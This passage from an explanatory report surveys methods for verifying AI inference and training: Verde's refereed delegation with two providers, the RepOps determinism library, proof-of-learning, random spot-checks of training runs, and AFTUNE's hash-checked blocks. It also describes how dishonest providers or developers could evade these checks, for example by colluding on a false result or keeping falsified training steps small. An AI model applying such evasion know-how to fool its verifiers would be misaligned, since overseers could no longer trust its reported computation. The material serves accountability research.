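*Seal, Then Sample* points out a weakness in each of two other recent methods. TensorCommitments checks only selected parts of a computation, so a provider's record can contain false values in the rest. TAO allows each operation a small error, but there is no general proof of how these errors combine across a whole model. A dishonest provider might be able to stay within the limit at every step and still change the answer.

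### Two providers and a referee

An auditor who can't run the model can pay two providers to run it. If their results match, the auditor accepts them. If not, at least one is wrong, and the auditor only needs to find the first point where the two computations differ. This method is called refereed delegation, and *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI models.

Suppose two providers each train a model for 8,000 steps and end up with different weights. The referee, who can be the customer, narrows down the dispute as follows:

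1. Both providers send hashes of the weights they saved every 400 steps. The hashes match at step 2,400 and differ at step 2,800.
2. Both repeat those 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps. The hashes match at step 2,520 and differ at step 2,540.
3. Both repeat those 20 steps and send a hash for each one. They first differ at step 2,531.
4. Both send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in step 2,531, and the referee finds the first operation that differs.
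5. If the providers agree on the inputs but not on the result, the referee repeats that one operation.

In the first three stages, the providers repeat 420 steps, just over 5% of the training. The referee might only have to do one matrix multiplication. If the dispute is about an answer instead of a training run, the same procedure starts at step 4.

The referee gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. If both are dishonest, the referee can catch one and still accept a false result from the other. If they collude and send the same false result, no dispute arises.

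The method also requires honest providers' results to match bit for bit, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order of addition on different GPUs. On one A100 GPU, it increased the time to run a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 58% and the time to train it by 67%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it increased running time by 98% and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) time by 126%. The customer also pays for the work twice. RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, while large models typically run in lower precision on several GPUs.

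Arun and colleagues said that this method took far less computation than cryptographic proofs, which they estimated to require at least 10,000 times as much as the original computation. The gap had narrowed by 2026, when the best proof systems took roughly 40 to 90 times as long as ordinary inference. These systems also don't need a second provider.

Our evaluator could in principle have used AWS and Anthropic as its two providers, because both serve Claude models. However, Anthropic's models run on three families of chip, and nobody has shown that the models can give identical results on all three. AWS and Anthropic are also business partners, so a reader might doubt that either would expose the other.

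### Checking how a model was trained

Even if an auditor shows that M's weights produced an answer, M's developer might have trained those weights differently than it claims. The developer might say that it never trained M on dangerous biology, or that training M used less computation than a legal limit. To check such claims, an auditor has to check the training run.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves copies of the weights during training and a verifier repeats the stretches where the weights changed most. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed using similar records to enforce rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they held, and inspectors would check that the declared training could have produced those weights. That year, Shavit also worked with Choi and Duvenaud on proof-of-training-data, which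 tests whether each saved copy fits the data it was just trained on unusually well.

Arun and colleagues object that proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data are narrow and lack rigorous guarantees. For instance, a developer that knows the verifier will rerun only the training steps that change the model most can try to keep the changes in its false steps small. In 2023, Jia and several of the original co-authors helped publish practical attacks on proof-of-learning.

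Choosing the stretches at random avoids that problem. Suppose the company from earlier that rented 512 H100s for 30 days admits to training a 70-billion-parameter model. A regulator could divide the month into 3,000 stretches of about 14 minutes and repeat 30 of them at random, which would take the same cluster about seven hours. If 10% of the stretches were false, the regulator would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the company had used forbidden data in just one stretch, the chance of finding it would be 1%.

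Storage is another obstacle. To repeat a stretch of training, the regulator needs the weights from the start of that stretch and the running averages that training software typically keeps. In 32-bit form, these take up about 840 GB per stretch, or 2.5 million GB for the whole month. The company could save fewer copies and recreate the rest on request, but only if it could repeat its own training exactly.

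Exact repetition is possible for small models. LMSYS reports that two separate reinforcement learning runs on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced identical curves. This required special settings in several layers of software, and at the time the repeatable mode worked only when the software split each operation across at most two GPUs. None of these projects checked a training run on the scale of 512 GPUs.

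*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for fine-tuning and inference with secret weights. The provider divides the work into blocks and saves hashes of the values at each block's boundaries. The customer can repeat any block inside a trusted execution environment. Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the saved values. The provider doesn't need special hardware because the customer accepts small numerical differences in the repeated results.

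A system like this could let an evaluator check some of Opus 4.7's work without a copy of the weights. But AWS would have had to save the boundary values on 30 May, and the evaluator would have to trust the maker of the protected hardware.
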